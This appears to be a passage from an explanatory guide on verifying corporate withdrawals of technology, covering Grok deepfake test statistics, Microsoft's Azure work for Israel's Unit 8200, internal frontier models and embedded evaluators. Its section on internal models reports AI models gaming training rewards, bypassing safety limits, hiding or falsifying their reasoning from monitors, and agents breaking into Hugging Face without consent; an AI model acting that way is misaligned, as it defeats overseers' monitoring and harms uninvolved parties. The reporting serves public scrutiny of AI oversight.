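If nothing had changed between the rounds, the best estimate of Grok's rate would be the combined one, 74 out of 98, or 75.5 per cent. The typical chance difference between two rounds of this size would then be

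√(0.755 × 0.245 × (1/55 + 1/43)) ≈ 0.088,

or 8.8 percentage points. The observed difference of 14.4 points is 1.64 times as large. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that big, in one direction or the other, about one time in ten (a *p*-value of about 0.10). Researchers usually ask for one in twenty before they treat a difference as real.

Grok may still have changed. The data are consistent with anything from a rise of 3 points to a fall of 32. The reporters would have needed about 140 requests in each round to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall of the size they observed. X and xAI could have helped by telling Reuters what they had changed between rounds, but they did not answer that question.

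All these ranges are also somewhat too narrow, because they were calculated as if every request were independent. Nine people made the requests, and some were follow-ups in a conversation where Grok had already agreed to something milder. With about six requests per person and a modest correlation of 0.2 between one person's results, the 55 requests in the first round would give only as much information as 27 independent ones, and the range for that round would widen to about 64 to 92 per cent. Even 64 per cent is a very high rate for requests that included a statement that the subject had not agreed.

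The rivals' clean record is limited evidence too. A system that complies with 5 per cent of requests will still produce no successes in 60 tries about one time in twenty, so a tester who gets 0 out of 60 cannot rule out a true rate near 5 per cent. When there are no successes, dividing 3 by the number of tries gives roughly the highest rate that the test cannot rule out.

| Tries without a success | Highest true rate that still fits |
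|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 150 | 2% |
| 300 | 1% |

If a product received a million such requests and fulfilled 1 per cent of them, it would produce 10,000 images. Refusals are therefore weak evidence that a capability is gone, unless the tester tried a great many times.

Reuters did not publish the number of requests it made to each rival, so nobody can calculate their limits exactly. Still, the evidence that the rivals differ from Grok is much stronger than the evidence that Grok changed between rounds. A rival as compliant as Grok was in late January would have had less than a 1 in 70,000 chance of refusing ten requests in a row.

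### From spring to autumn

Later evidence came mostly from searches for images that other people had made. In April, NBC News' *Musk's Grok AI chatbot is still making sexual deepfakes* reported dozens of sexualised images and videos of real women posted on X over the previous month. None of the women were naked, none appeared to be minors, and the number of such posts seemed to have fallen sharply since January. Grok ignored or refused many of the requests that NBC saw, and users who succeeded had mostly asked indirectly. Posts dated 12 March and 6 April, among others, show that Grok was still making some of this material on X itself, where the limits were strictest.

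NBC's reporters could say much less about the private settings. Experts told them it was hard to study what people made in the app, on the website or in the Grok tab. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that searches for child abuse images, could not look for criminal material behind Grok's paywall.

WIRED's *Grok Is Still Hosting Sexualized Deepfakes of Famous Women* (2026) gives a partial view of the website in June. It describes a review of hundreds of public links on Grok.com, dozens of which led to sexualised images or videos. Several showed celebrities, and one showed Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a member of Congress. Some of the material was animated or entirely invented, while some looked like photographs.

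The pages had no time stamps. Some of the links had appeared on X only days earlier, but people can share old pictures. WIRED's findings therefore prove that Grok.com was still hosting this material in June, but only suggest that Grok was still making it. The count of dozens out of hundreds doesn't give a rate either, because pictures on the site did not seem to be public by default. After WIRED asked about the links, the explicit material it had found was no longer available.

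That month, Canada's privacy commissioner also had not yet seen evidence that the new restrictions worked, according to InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. The commissioner's preliminary view was that xAI might have broken privacy law by launching the tool without proper safeguards.

The Guardian tested direct requests again in the autumn. Its reporter Johana Bhuiyan gave several chatbots an image of a woman in a hijab, and both Grok and ChatGPT removed the headscarf when asked, as Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (2026) reported on 2 October. Both declined to remove a woman's dress. Grok then offered a "less explicit version" that might replace the dress with underwear or a different outfit, according to SmarterArticles' *Unveiled by a Prompt* (2026).

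This is some evidence that Grok was stricter than when The Verge tested it in January. But the woman in the picture was AI-generated, whereas X's promise concerned real people, and the test was a handful of requests that didn't measure how often Grok complied. The offer of underwear is also a reason to count milder versions separately. A tester who recorded only that Grok didn't remove the dress would miss that it offered an edit X had promised to stop the Grok account from making to images of real people. Conger and colleagues noticed a similar pattern on X in January, when Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

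No outlet seems to have repeated the Reuters requests since January, so there is no rate for late 2026 to compare with the rates of 82 and 67 per cent.

### What the tests reveal about intent

On 14 January, Musk said publicly that Grok made images only when users asked and would "refuse to produce anything illegal" (Insurance Journal, 2026). In an announcement the same day, X said it had zero tolerance for non-consensual nudity. When Reuters sent detailed questions about its results, xAI repeatedly replied "Legacy Media Lies". At a Dutch court hearing in March, xAI argued that it could not stop all abuse and should not be punished for what malicious users did. After NBC's April story, X said it strictly prohibited the use of its tools "to undress real people" and listed its safeguards, including prompt filters, frequent model updates and continuous monitoring of public use.

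The argument from impossibility fits the evidence from X in April better than the evidence from private use in January. On X, users mostly had to find a way round the limits, as one would expect if the company was trying to block them and hadn't fully succeeded. In private use, a plain request was usually enough, even when the user said the person had not consented. Three competitors refused the same requests, so it was technically possible to block them. xAI's private chatbot either had no working safeguard against such requests or had a very loose one.

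It also had public notice of the problem. On 7 January, AI Forensics and WIRED reported that Grok.com could produce fully explicit pornography. X's statement a week later mentioned neither the website nor the app, and this omission was probably not an oversight. xAI may have decided to keep the website and app permissive, which would be relocation, or it may still have been working on them, which would be poor enforcement.

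Musk defended Grok's adult mode as allowing only upper-body nudity, in line with R-rated films in the United States, according to TechCentral.ie. Because xAI offered some nudity on purpose, finding nudity on Grok.com does not by itself contradict the company's statements. Evidence against the company has to involve photographs of real people, as the Reuters and NBC tests did, or content beyond the limit Musk described, such as the full nudity and sexual acts that AI Forensics reported. Content beyond that limit could equally mean that xAI had lost control of the feature.

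The attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon have since raised the question of intent in court. Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026) reported their suits against several of Musk's companies on 23 November. According to O’Shei's *State lawsuits target missing guardrails in Grok* (2026), the states allege that the company knowingly failed to block these images while it advertised strong protections. To prove that, they will need to show what people at the company knew and decided in January, which no number of requests from outside can establish.

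## Use that outsiders cannot see: leaks, staff and resident evaluators

Outsiders can test a product only if they can open it, and they can search purchase records only if the buyer has to publish them. Neither method works for an intelligence agency, which keeps its contracts secret and works in accounts that nobody else can enter. They also fail when a developer uses its own model, because that use requires no contract and so leaves no tender, price list or help page to find.

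Even a leaked contract may reveal little about how a customer uses a cloud service. Cloud companies charge for storage by volume and computing by time, so an invoice can look the same whether the customer keeps tax forms or intercepted phone calls.

The remaining evidence comes from people who have been inside the company. Staff leak documents or talk to journalists, companies make disclosures that regulators and courts demand, and some companies now let outside evaluators in. In each case somebody decided what to pass on, so anyone checking the evidence needs to know what that person could see and who could remove parts of what was passed on.

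### Microsoft and Unit 8200

On 6 August 2025, the Guardian and two partner outlets reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli army's electronic intelligence branch, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* traces the project to a meeting in late 2021 between Yossi Sariel, who then led the unit, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Microsoft engineers then built a separate, customised area of Azure with the unit. This let the unit store the calls of millions of people, up from the tens of thousands of suspects whose calls its own servers could hold. Israeli sources described the goal as storing "a million calls an hour".

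The reporters worked from leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. According to the documents, Microsoft held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands by July 2025. That is enough for about 200 million hours of audio, but nobody could tell how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200, because dozens of army units bought Azure services. Daily Sabah's *Microsoft curbs some services to Israel over mass Gaza surveillance* adds that internal Microsoft data linked several Azure subscriptions to the unit.

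The intelligence sources explained what the files were and how officers used them. Three said the unit had drawn on the recordings to plan lethal air strikes in Gaza, and several said the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks. These accounts are harder to verify than the documents, but the documents alone show only that the unit was a large customer.

Microsoft replied that it had not known of any surveillance of civilians through its services, that its work with the unit was on cybersecurity, and that Nadella had attended only ten minutes of the 2021 meeting. After publication, the army's spokesperson went further and said Microsoft "is not and has not been working with the IDF" on storing or processing data.

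### One customer, two reviews

In May 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that a first review had found no evidence that the Israeli defence ministry had broken the company's terms of service. For that review, Microsoft's own staff and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. Nine days after the Guardian's story, the company ordered a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling.

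The second review reached a different result within six weeks. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had found evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services (Smith, 2025, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). That finding is very hard to reconcile with the army's denial.

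The second review had more specific claims to investigate, because the reporters had named a unit, a country and a type of file. The first had started from general concerns about harm in Gaza. Smith thanked the Guardian and acknowledged, as companies rarely do, that some of the newspaper's sources, outside Microsoft, had information about the use of its product that the company could not access because of its privacy commitments to customers.

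Microsoft reviewed its own business records, such as financial statements, emails and internal messages, and never opened the customer's files. It had good reason, since few organisations would trust a cloud company that read their data to check up on them. But such a review can detect misuse only if it affects billing or usage data, or if somebody mentioned it in writing. When a cloud company says it found no evidence of misuse, a reader should therefore ask whether it looked at the content. In its May statement, Microsoft warned that it could not see what customers did on their own servers or on other companies' clouds, but it gave no such warning about files on Azure itself.

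Confirming part of a leak doesn't confirm the rest. The September findings support the reporting on storage and AI services, but they don't establish whether Nadella knew what the unit meant to store, which Microsoft denies, or whether the recordings contributed to particular air strikes.

Headquarters may also have known less than its local office. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) cites a report in Globes, an Israeli business newspaper, that Microsoft investigated whether its Israeli subsidiary had been open with headquarters about the ministry's use of its systems. The subsidiary's head, Alon Haimovich, left in May 2026, and several managers from its governance division reportedly left too. Microsoft's final public summary omits the departures. EFF objected that "we shouldn't have to infer the connection" between Haimovich's exit and the investigation.

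An intelligence source told +972 Magazine that executives at the subsidiary were not supposed to know exactly what the project was, but that anyone who heard "audio files" and "no more space" could work it out. Microsoft has since promised to review how it oversees staff who hold security clearances outside the United States. An employee with a foreign government's clearance may not be free to tell head office what a customer is doing. The company's work can then differ from its policy, much as Meyer and Rowan described, with headquarters banning mass surveillance while a sales team has reasons not to ask about it.

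### What Microsoft switched off, and what it kept supplying

In September, Microsoft "ceased and disabled" certain subscriptions held by one unit of the ministry, along with their cloud storage and AI services. Smith did not name the unit or say how many subscriptions were affected. He told employees that Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel would continue.

Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, lists what the company still provides to the ministry: software, professional services, Azure cloud services, and Azure AI services including language translation. Many Office and Windows licences also continued, according to The Decoder. No Azure for Apartheid, a campaign by Microsoft workers, welcomed the decision but complained that the company had "only disabled a small subset of services to only one unit" (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

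The promise in Smith's announcement covered only a set of services and one unit, and he mentioned some of the work that would continue. But in the same message he stated a much wider principle, that Microsoft does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians anywhere. A reader who relied on that principle would expect the company to have checked every unit of the ministry.

A checker would therefore add the ministry's other units to the list of settings. The outlets behind the August story reported that the army used Azure to transcribe and translate intercepted communications, and the ministry can still buy translation from Microsoft. If another unit used it, the billing records would look much the same whether the unit was translating foreign newspapers or phone calls. Nobody has produced evidence that a second unit took over the disabled work.

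The September decision did not mention another disputed use of Azure. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, alleges that Azure hosts critical parts of Al Minasseq, which it calls "central to Israel's control of Palestinians' movement", according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ICCL files Gaza complaint against Microsoft*. If the allegation is right, this use may contradict Microsoft's wider principle, though not its narrow promise.

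In May 2026, EFF and four other groups asked Microsoft to publish its findings. The summary that followed describes new procedures, including stricter reviews before national security contracts and an anonymous channel for employees' concerns. But it adds almost no facts to what Smith had written in September. Without opening any files, Microsoft could have published how many of the ministry's subscriptions it examined, how many it disabled and how many remain.

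### Who moved the recordings

The recordings were removed from Azure before anyone outside could examine them. Ynetnews' *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* relays the Guardian's finding that up to 8,000 terabytes had been stored in a Dutch data centre and were hastily moved after the August story. Sources said the data might be going to Amazon Web Services. Neither the army nor Amazon responded to questions.

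Microsoft itself said the customer had ended up storing the data with another provider, which is good evidence that the data left. The evidence that it went to Amazon comes from anonymous sources. Amazon's involvement is plausible, since Amazon and Google had committed to building data centres in Israel under a government programme called Nimbus, and the army had reportedly moved photographs to Amazon's cloud in 2024 for face recognition. But nobody has published a document showing that these recordings are on Amazon's servers. Amazon did not acknowledge a request from EFF to explain how it was keeping its human rights promises.

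If the ministry moved the recordings by itself, this was relocation by the customer. Microsoft does not control Amazon's servers, so continued use there would not be relocation by Microsoft. The distinction doesn't help the people whose calls the unit recorded, but it changes who is responsible for what. The checker would then have to find out what Amazon had promised. Amazon's pause on police face recognition covers neither armies nor stored phone calls, so the surveillance could continue in full without either company breaking a specific commitment.

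The ICCL has made an allegation that would shift some responsibility back to Microsoft. In December 2025, it complained to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which enforces European privacy law on many large technology companies. The Irish Times' *Complaint filed against Microsoft Ireland* (2025) describes the evidence as screengrabs from Microsoft's systems, supplied by whistleblowers. They purportedly show that Microsoft greatly raised the quotas on how much data a customer can move in and out of storage at one time. The transfer allegedly began on 7 August, the day after the story appeared and eight days before Microsoft announced its review.

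The quota matters because there was so much data to move. Moving 8,000 terabytes in eight days requires an average speed of about 93 gigabits a second, or 93 times that of a very fast home connection. At a tenth of that speed, the transfer would have taken 80 days, and nearly 40 per cent of the recordings would still have been on Microsoft's servers when it disabled the services on 25 September. Nobody has published the actual speed or end date of the transfer, so these figures only illustrate what a higher limit could achieve.

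Bloomberg's *Microsoft Helped Israel Hide Illegal Tracking, Activists Say* (2025) reports that the ICCL's complaint relies on employees' allegations that Microsoft helped remove evidence from Europe. Microsoft answered that customers own their data, that this customer chose to transfer it, and that the transfer "in no way impeded" the investigation. That is probably true of Microsoft's own review, since its investigators had decided not to read the files anyway. But it does not address the ICCL's complaint that European regulators lost the chance to seize the files.

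Genuine screengrabs would prove that someone at Microsoft, or an automatic system, granted the increase, but not that the person knew what the files contained. Cloud customers ask for higher limits for many ordinary reasons, though the timing makes an ordinary explanation harder to believe here. The record of the request should settle much of this, because it ought to include the customer's reason and the name of whoever approved it. The commission, unlike journalists, can demand that record. In December 2025 it was still assessing the complaint.

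Even if the ICCL is right, the help does not fit the definition of relocation, because it came seven weeks before Microsoft withdrew anything. It would still make the withdrawal look like a much smaller sacrifice, since Microsoft would have closed a storage account after helping the customer empty it. The AI services it disabled at the same time may still have been in use, however.

### Models that a laboratory keeps for itself

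Microsoft and its customer were separate organisations, and people in both talked. A laboratory that uses its own model is developer, supplier and customer at once, so evidence can come from fewer places.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, 24 November 2026) reported that Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates told Mills that the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Staff were discussing whether to reserve future models for internal use, and some wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

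The sources described two technical problems. First, developers train these models partly by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating, sometimes by bypassing safety restrictions. Second, developers monitor models by reading the reasoning they write before they act, but the sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it.

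OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson added that the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of models, and that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost. It had already delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. In the replies Mills quotes, neither company denied that the stronger models exist.

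If a company finishes a powerful model but doesn't put it on sale, whether that counts as restraint depends on what the company says about the settings where the model can still be used.

| What the laboratory says | What it does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| "We will not sell this model. Our researchers and ten named partners use it." | Keeps to that | Narrow promise: a declared limited release |
| The same | Quietly supplies an eleventh partner | Relocation |
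| "This model is too dangerous to use." | Lets its engineers use it every day | Relocation |
| The same | Bans internal use, but its controls fail and some teams keep access | Poor enforcement |
| "We are holding this model back for now." | Later announces that it is on sale | Reversal |
| Nothing | Uses the model internally | No withdrawal to check |

Real statements are rarely so clear, and most of the ambiguity comes from the words "release" and "deploy". Releasing a model usually means giving it to people outside the company, so a promise not to release it does not rule out internal use. "Deploy" can cover both internal and external use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has sections on monitoring "internal deployments" and on the review a model goes through before an internal deployment. If a company that uses the word this way announced that it had not deployed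 a model while hundreds of its engineers were working with it, the statement would be false by the company's own usage.

On the public evidence, neither company has relocated a capability in this way. Anthropic's August report covers unreleased models, including an internal one called Model 2, which the company rated slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. Both companies have also shown people results from unreleased models. An Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that came from an unreleased research version of Claude. The reported plan to keep future models inside the companies is still under debate, and the test will be how the companies describe it if they go ahead.

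Mills describes one option under discussion, in which the strongest models stay inside the laboratories and outsiders get access through products for business, science and mathematics. A partner such as a drug company could then use a model that its developer had described as unreleased. A checker would ask for a list of partners, or at least their number and industries, and the date each got access.

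### Which risks remain when the public has no access

Holding a model back from the public stops criminals outside the company from using it to help with a cyberattack or a weapon. The company can also cut off a few thousand employees faster than millions of customers. It knows who its users are and can record everything they do.

When the danger comes from the model's own behaviour, the model may have more opportunity to do harm inside the company than outside it, because engineers use it on the code, computers and training runs that will produce the next model. Anthropic also argues in the August report that catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) is unlikely to come from outside use compared with internal use.

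Unreleased models can also harm people outside the company. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Mills attributes the break-in to unreleased models. Hugging Face had never agreed to take part in the test.

Withholding a model from public use still leaves the risk that someone steals it, that employees misuse it, or that the company uses it to advance its own research faster than it can make the results safe. It also ends the independent testing that happens when a model is on sale and thousands of outsiders find and publish its faults. If only staff can use the model, the public has to rely on the company, and anyone else it gives access, to find and report those faults.

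### Evaluators inside the company

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, ran an early trial of such access in February and March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in its assessment of risks from the AI agents they used internally. In its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text.

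In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and compared the arrangement to examiners who work inside a bank. The company said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious users or competitors, so evaluators would see the material and publish their reasoned conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, as Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) also reports. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

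OpenAI followed in mid-November. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), it announced agreements with METR and three other organisations that study how AI models behave: Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

| Arrangement | What the evaluators can see | Can the company stop publication? | What can it remove or delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment risks, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Yes | Any part of the review |
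| Six METR staff at Anthropic | Much of what an employee can see | No | Sensitive details, through redactions that Anthropic describes as narrow |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | Whatever falls within each one's agreed scope | No, they publish independently | Confidential information; OpenAI can also request a delay |

The October review had the weakest formal protection, but Anthropic removed nothing from it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they made only minor changes after the company's feedback, including some to their method, and kept all their conclusions.

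The opposite happened in November. METR had far more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. For this assessment, it had the right to redact anything non-public, which includes nearly everything an evaluator learns inside a company.

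The two results make sense together. The October reviewers read one document written by Anthropic and published mostly judgements about it. The November team saw raw evidence of how far AI was speeding up the company's research, which is extremely commercially sensitive. More access gives evaluators more evidence to base a judgement on, but readers may see less of that evidence.

As a safeguard against this, METR had secured the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can't check the hidden evidence, but they know roughly how much there is. METR cautioned that much of it had several plausible interpretations, so even complete publication might not have settled the argument.

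### What the withheld examples changed

The October review is the best evidence so far of what a private version of a disclosure can add. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. Jurkovic and colleagues thought this was probably right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

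The private report also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. After reading them, the reviewers thought the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had an innocent reason for omitting the examples, because detailed accounts of monitoring failures could help somebody get past the monitors. But the public version still made the monitoring look better than it was, and readers had no way to find this out.

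METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which also drew on private data, found a similar difference on another subject. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates research.

These reviews describe models from 15 July. If the risk was low mainly because the models were not capable enough to do great harm, the conclusion weakens with each more capable model. By late November, employees were telling Axios about systems they considered far more powerful than anything on sale.

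None of these evaluators had the job of checking whether a company kept a promise to withdraw something, though they could do it fairly easily. Someone with an employee's access can find out whether a withheld model is in daily use, how many people use it, and which partners have it. Those answers would rarely reveal trade secrets, so a company would have little ground for redacting them. The public could ask both laboratories to add these questions to the evaluators' scope.

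A bank can't send its government examiners home, but METR is inside Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. Anthropic has said that evaluators should hold no shares in the developer and should not depend on it for money or operations, but they still depend on it for access. An evaluator who expects to be invited back has some reason to be gentle. METR's October review wasn't gentle, which is encouraging. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has said that expertise and tests that others can repeat matter alongside access.

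### Staff as a source after the OpenAI dismissals

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

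The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company that develops powerful models has good reason to control who receives technical details, and a researcher can break a reasonable rule while doing useful work. It would help to know what information the three passed on, whether METR was entitled to it, and whether OpenAI had punished other employees for similar breaches. Until somebody publishes those details, the case can't show either that OpenAI dismissed people for raising concerns or that its rules leave enough room for raising them.

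The effect on other employees doesn't depend on who is right. Someone who works with an outside evaluator now knows that a mistake about what to share could end their career, and may decide to share less. Suppose 200 people know that a company still uses a capability it claims to have stopped using, and each has a 1 per cent chance of telling a journalist in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one tells a journalist that year is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87 per cent. If fear halves each person's chance, the figure falls to 63 per cent.

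When only 20 people know, the chance of a leak is 18 per cent before the scare and about 10 per cent after it. A year without leaks is therefore fairly good evidence against a secret shared by hundreds of employees, but almost none against one kept by a small team. One dismissal frightens many employees at once, so their decisions aren't really independent, and silence after a well-known case is weaker evidence than these figures suggest.

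People kept talking after the dismissals. Six weeks later, Mills found more than two dozen sources, though the story names none of the insiders. Anonymous sources are harder to assess, since a reader can't tell whether they work on the models or heard about them from colleagues. People who call a reporter are also likely to be more worried than those who don't. The sources' agreement that stronger models exist is good evidence, because many employees would know. Their view that executives may put profit before safety is an opinion about other people's motives, and two dozen people who talk to each other at work may share it without separate grounds.

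Documents avoid some of these problems, which is why the Microsoft leaks carried more weight than Charles Forrest's unverified allegations about Amazon. The strongest leaks combine a document with someone who can explain it. For each claim, a checker should note whether it comes from a document, something the source saw or something the source heard, then look for an official record that could confirm at least one detail. In the Unit 8200 case, Microsoft confirmed the storage in the Netherlands seven weeks after the story appeared.

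## Reaching a verdict on a withdrawal

A checker who has searched the records and tested the product will often have evidence that points in several directions. Three questions, asked separately for each setting on the list, turn it into a verdict:

1. Does the capability continue in this setting?
2. Does the promise cover the setting, both as the organisation wrote it and as a reasonable reader would understand it?
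3. Did the organisation know that the capability continued there, and did it say so?

The order matters because people tend to start with the third question and argue about a company's motives before anyone has shown that the capability is still running.

| Does it continue? | Does the promise cover the setting? | Did the organisation know, and say so? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No, in every setting a reasonable reader would include | | | Genuine restraint |
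| Yes | No, on either reading | | Narrow promise |
| Yes | Only on the wider reading | It disclosed the use, or confirmed it when asked | Narrow promise |
| Yes | Only on the wider reading | It knew and kept quiet | Relocation |
| Yes | Yes, as written | It knew, left the setting open and kept quiet | Relocation |
| Yes | Yes, on either reading | It tried to stop the capability and failed | Poor enforcement |
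| Yes | Yes, on either reading | It announced that it was resuming | Reversal |

The hardest cases are those where the written promise omits a setting that most readers would think it covers. If only the wording counted, a company could escape any charge by hiring a careful lawyer, but if only the public's impression counted, it could be guilty of breaking promises it never made. The third question decides these cases. A company that confirms the continued use when asked has made a narrow promise, however many people misread it, but one that knows about the misunderstanding and won't answer is benefiting from it.

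An organisation may not know that a capability continues, as Microsoft said of the Israeli army's stored phone calls. Once somebody shows it the evidence, its actions over the next few weeks show whether it enforced the withdrawal poorly or relocated the capability.

The verdict on one company can differ by setting and date. It can also be "unresolved", and often should be, because concluding that a company relocated a capability means accusing it of hiding something, which requires stronger evidence than concluding that its promise was narrow.

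### How far a piece of evidence should move the verdict

Evidence supports an explanation only if it is likelier when that explanation is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the first probability by the second. To use it, the checker writes the starting belief as odds and multiplies:

odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the explanation is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false).

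A ratio of 1 changes nothing, and a ratio of 100 makes an unlikely explanation probable. The probabilities in the two examples below are illustrative.

The first example is an inventory entry like the FBI's. A checker thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that an agency uses face comparison, then finds an entry that names the product but not the function. Such an entry is 90 per cent likely if the agency uses face comparison and 50 per cent likely if it uses the product for something else, so the ratio is 1.8. Out of 100 agencies like this one, 30 use face comparison, and the entry appears for 27 of those and for 35 of the other 70. So 27 of the 62 agencies with an entry, or 44 per cent, use face comparison.

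The entry is worth finding, but it leaves more doubt than most headlines suggest. People who started far apart should still disagree after seeing it. Someone who began at 10 per cent should end at 17, and someone who began at 60 should end at 73.

Checkers most often go wrong by counting the same evidence twice. If three news articles all rest on that one entry and the checker multiplies by 1.8 for each, their belief rises to 71 per cent without any new information. A refusal to comment is also almost no evidence if the organisation refuses all such questions. The FBI declined to comment on any aspect of Computer Weekly's story, and it would probably have done so whatever it was using.

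A record of the agency's account permissions would be much better evidence. Every agency that uses face comparison must have permission for it, while perhaps one in ten of the agencies that don't use it has permission anyway because an administrator switched everything on. Finding the permission would therefore have a likelihood ratio of 10 and raise the probability of use from 44 to 89 per cent.

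The second example uses the first round of the Reuters test, in which Grok met 45 of 55 requests. Suppose a blocked capability would still get through in 10 per cent of tries and an open one in 80 per cent. Each delivery is then eight times likelier if the capability is open, and each failure is about four and a half times likelier if it is blocked. Over the whole round,

(0.8 ÷ 0.1)⁴⁵ × (0.2 ÷ 0.9)¹⁰ ≈ 10³⁴.

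Even someone who began 99.9 per cent sure that the block worked would have to give up that view. Nobody should take the number itself literally, because it assumes that the requests were independent. The remaining doubt is whether the testers used the setting they thought they were using and judged the pictures fairly, and more requests of the same kind wouldn't reduce that doubt.

The checker can't tell from the same 45 deliveries why the capability is still available. A company that deliberately left it on would deliver about 80 per cent of the time, and so would a company whose safeguard had broken that badly. The likelihood ratio between those two explanations is 1, so the deliveries should not change the checker's view of the motive.

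### Signs of restraint, and where each one fails

Evidence about motive has to come from the company's behaviour. People commonly use six signs to tell restraint from relocation. Each sign is useful only to the extent that a relocating company would find it hard to imitate, which is the condition Spence set for any signal. Each also has a counterexample.

Lost revenue is the most intuitive sign of restraint, since a company that loses money by a withdrawal is at least not pretending to act, but it doesn't reliably show how much the withdrawal achieved. A withdrawal can have an effect without losing the company money. The first Grok limit cost X little and may have earned it money, because it kept image creation for paying users, yet according to The New York Times (2026) it significantly reduced the number of images. A company can also lose revenue with very little restraint. Microsoft gave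 up some business when it disabled the Israeli unit's storage, but the customer had already moved the recordings elsewhere.

Companies can often reverse the deletion of data or models. Meta promised in 2021 to delete its face templates, but three years later it was matching faces on Facebook again. It could do this because software can make new templates from the photographs people leave online. Deletion is stronger evidence of restraint when the company also destroys whatever it would need to rebuild what it deleted.

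A promise that names every setting is easy to check, but it can still be narrow. Microsoft's policy, as Wilding quotes it, prohibits use of its Azure face service "by or for state or local police in the US". The words "by or for" cover contractors, which Amazon's pause never mentions, and "state or local" makes clear that federal agencies fall outside the policy. The promise is better written than Amazon's, but a police force in another country could still buy the service without breaking it.

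A company that accepts outside checks takes a risk, provided the checker examines the right thing. HireVue's outside audit covered fairness and bias in one kind of hiring, so it couldn't confirm that facial analysis had stopped everywhere. A refusal is easier to interpret. In February 2019, Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from California, asked Amazon whether it audited police use of Rekognition for secret surveillance. In a June 2020 letter, he still listed the question as unanswered (Gomez, 2020).

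Unlike a blog post, changed contract terms bind customers, so they usually count in a company's favour. Amazon's counted only partly in its favour, because they narrowed the pause to criminal investigations. The checker needs to compare what the new terms allow with what the company promised in its announcement, because a change in terms proves little by itself.

A fast correction is weak evidence of restraint when the company corrects only what the reporter found. The explicit pictures that WIRED found on Grok.com in June disappeared after the magazine asked about them, but removing them required no change to Grok. A tester has to go back and try new requests to learn whether the company fixed the cause.

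A full list of settings, with permission for somebody to inspect them, is probably the most informative evidence. A company that had relocated a capability would have to lie in the list or keep the inspector out, and either would leave a record. The other signs can help confirm a verdict, but a determined company could produce all of them and still keep its most profitable setting open.

### The three main cases

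These verdicts stand as of early December 2026.

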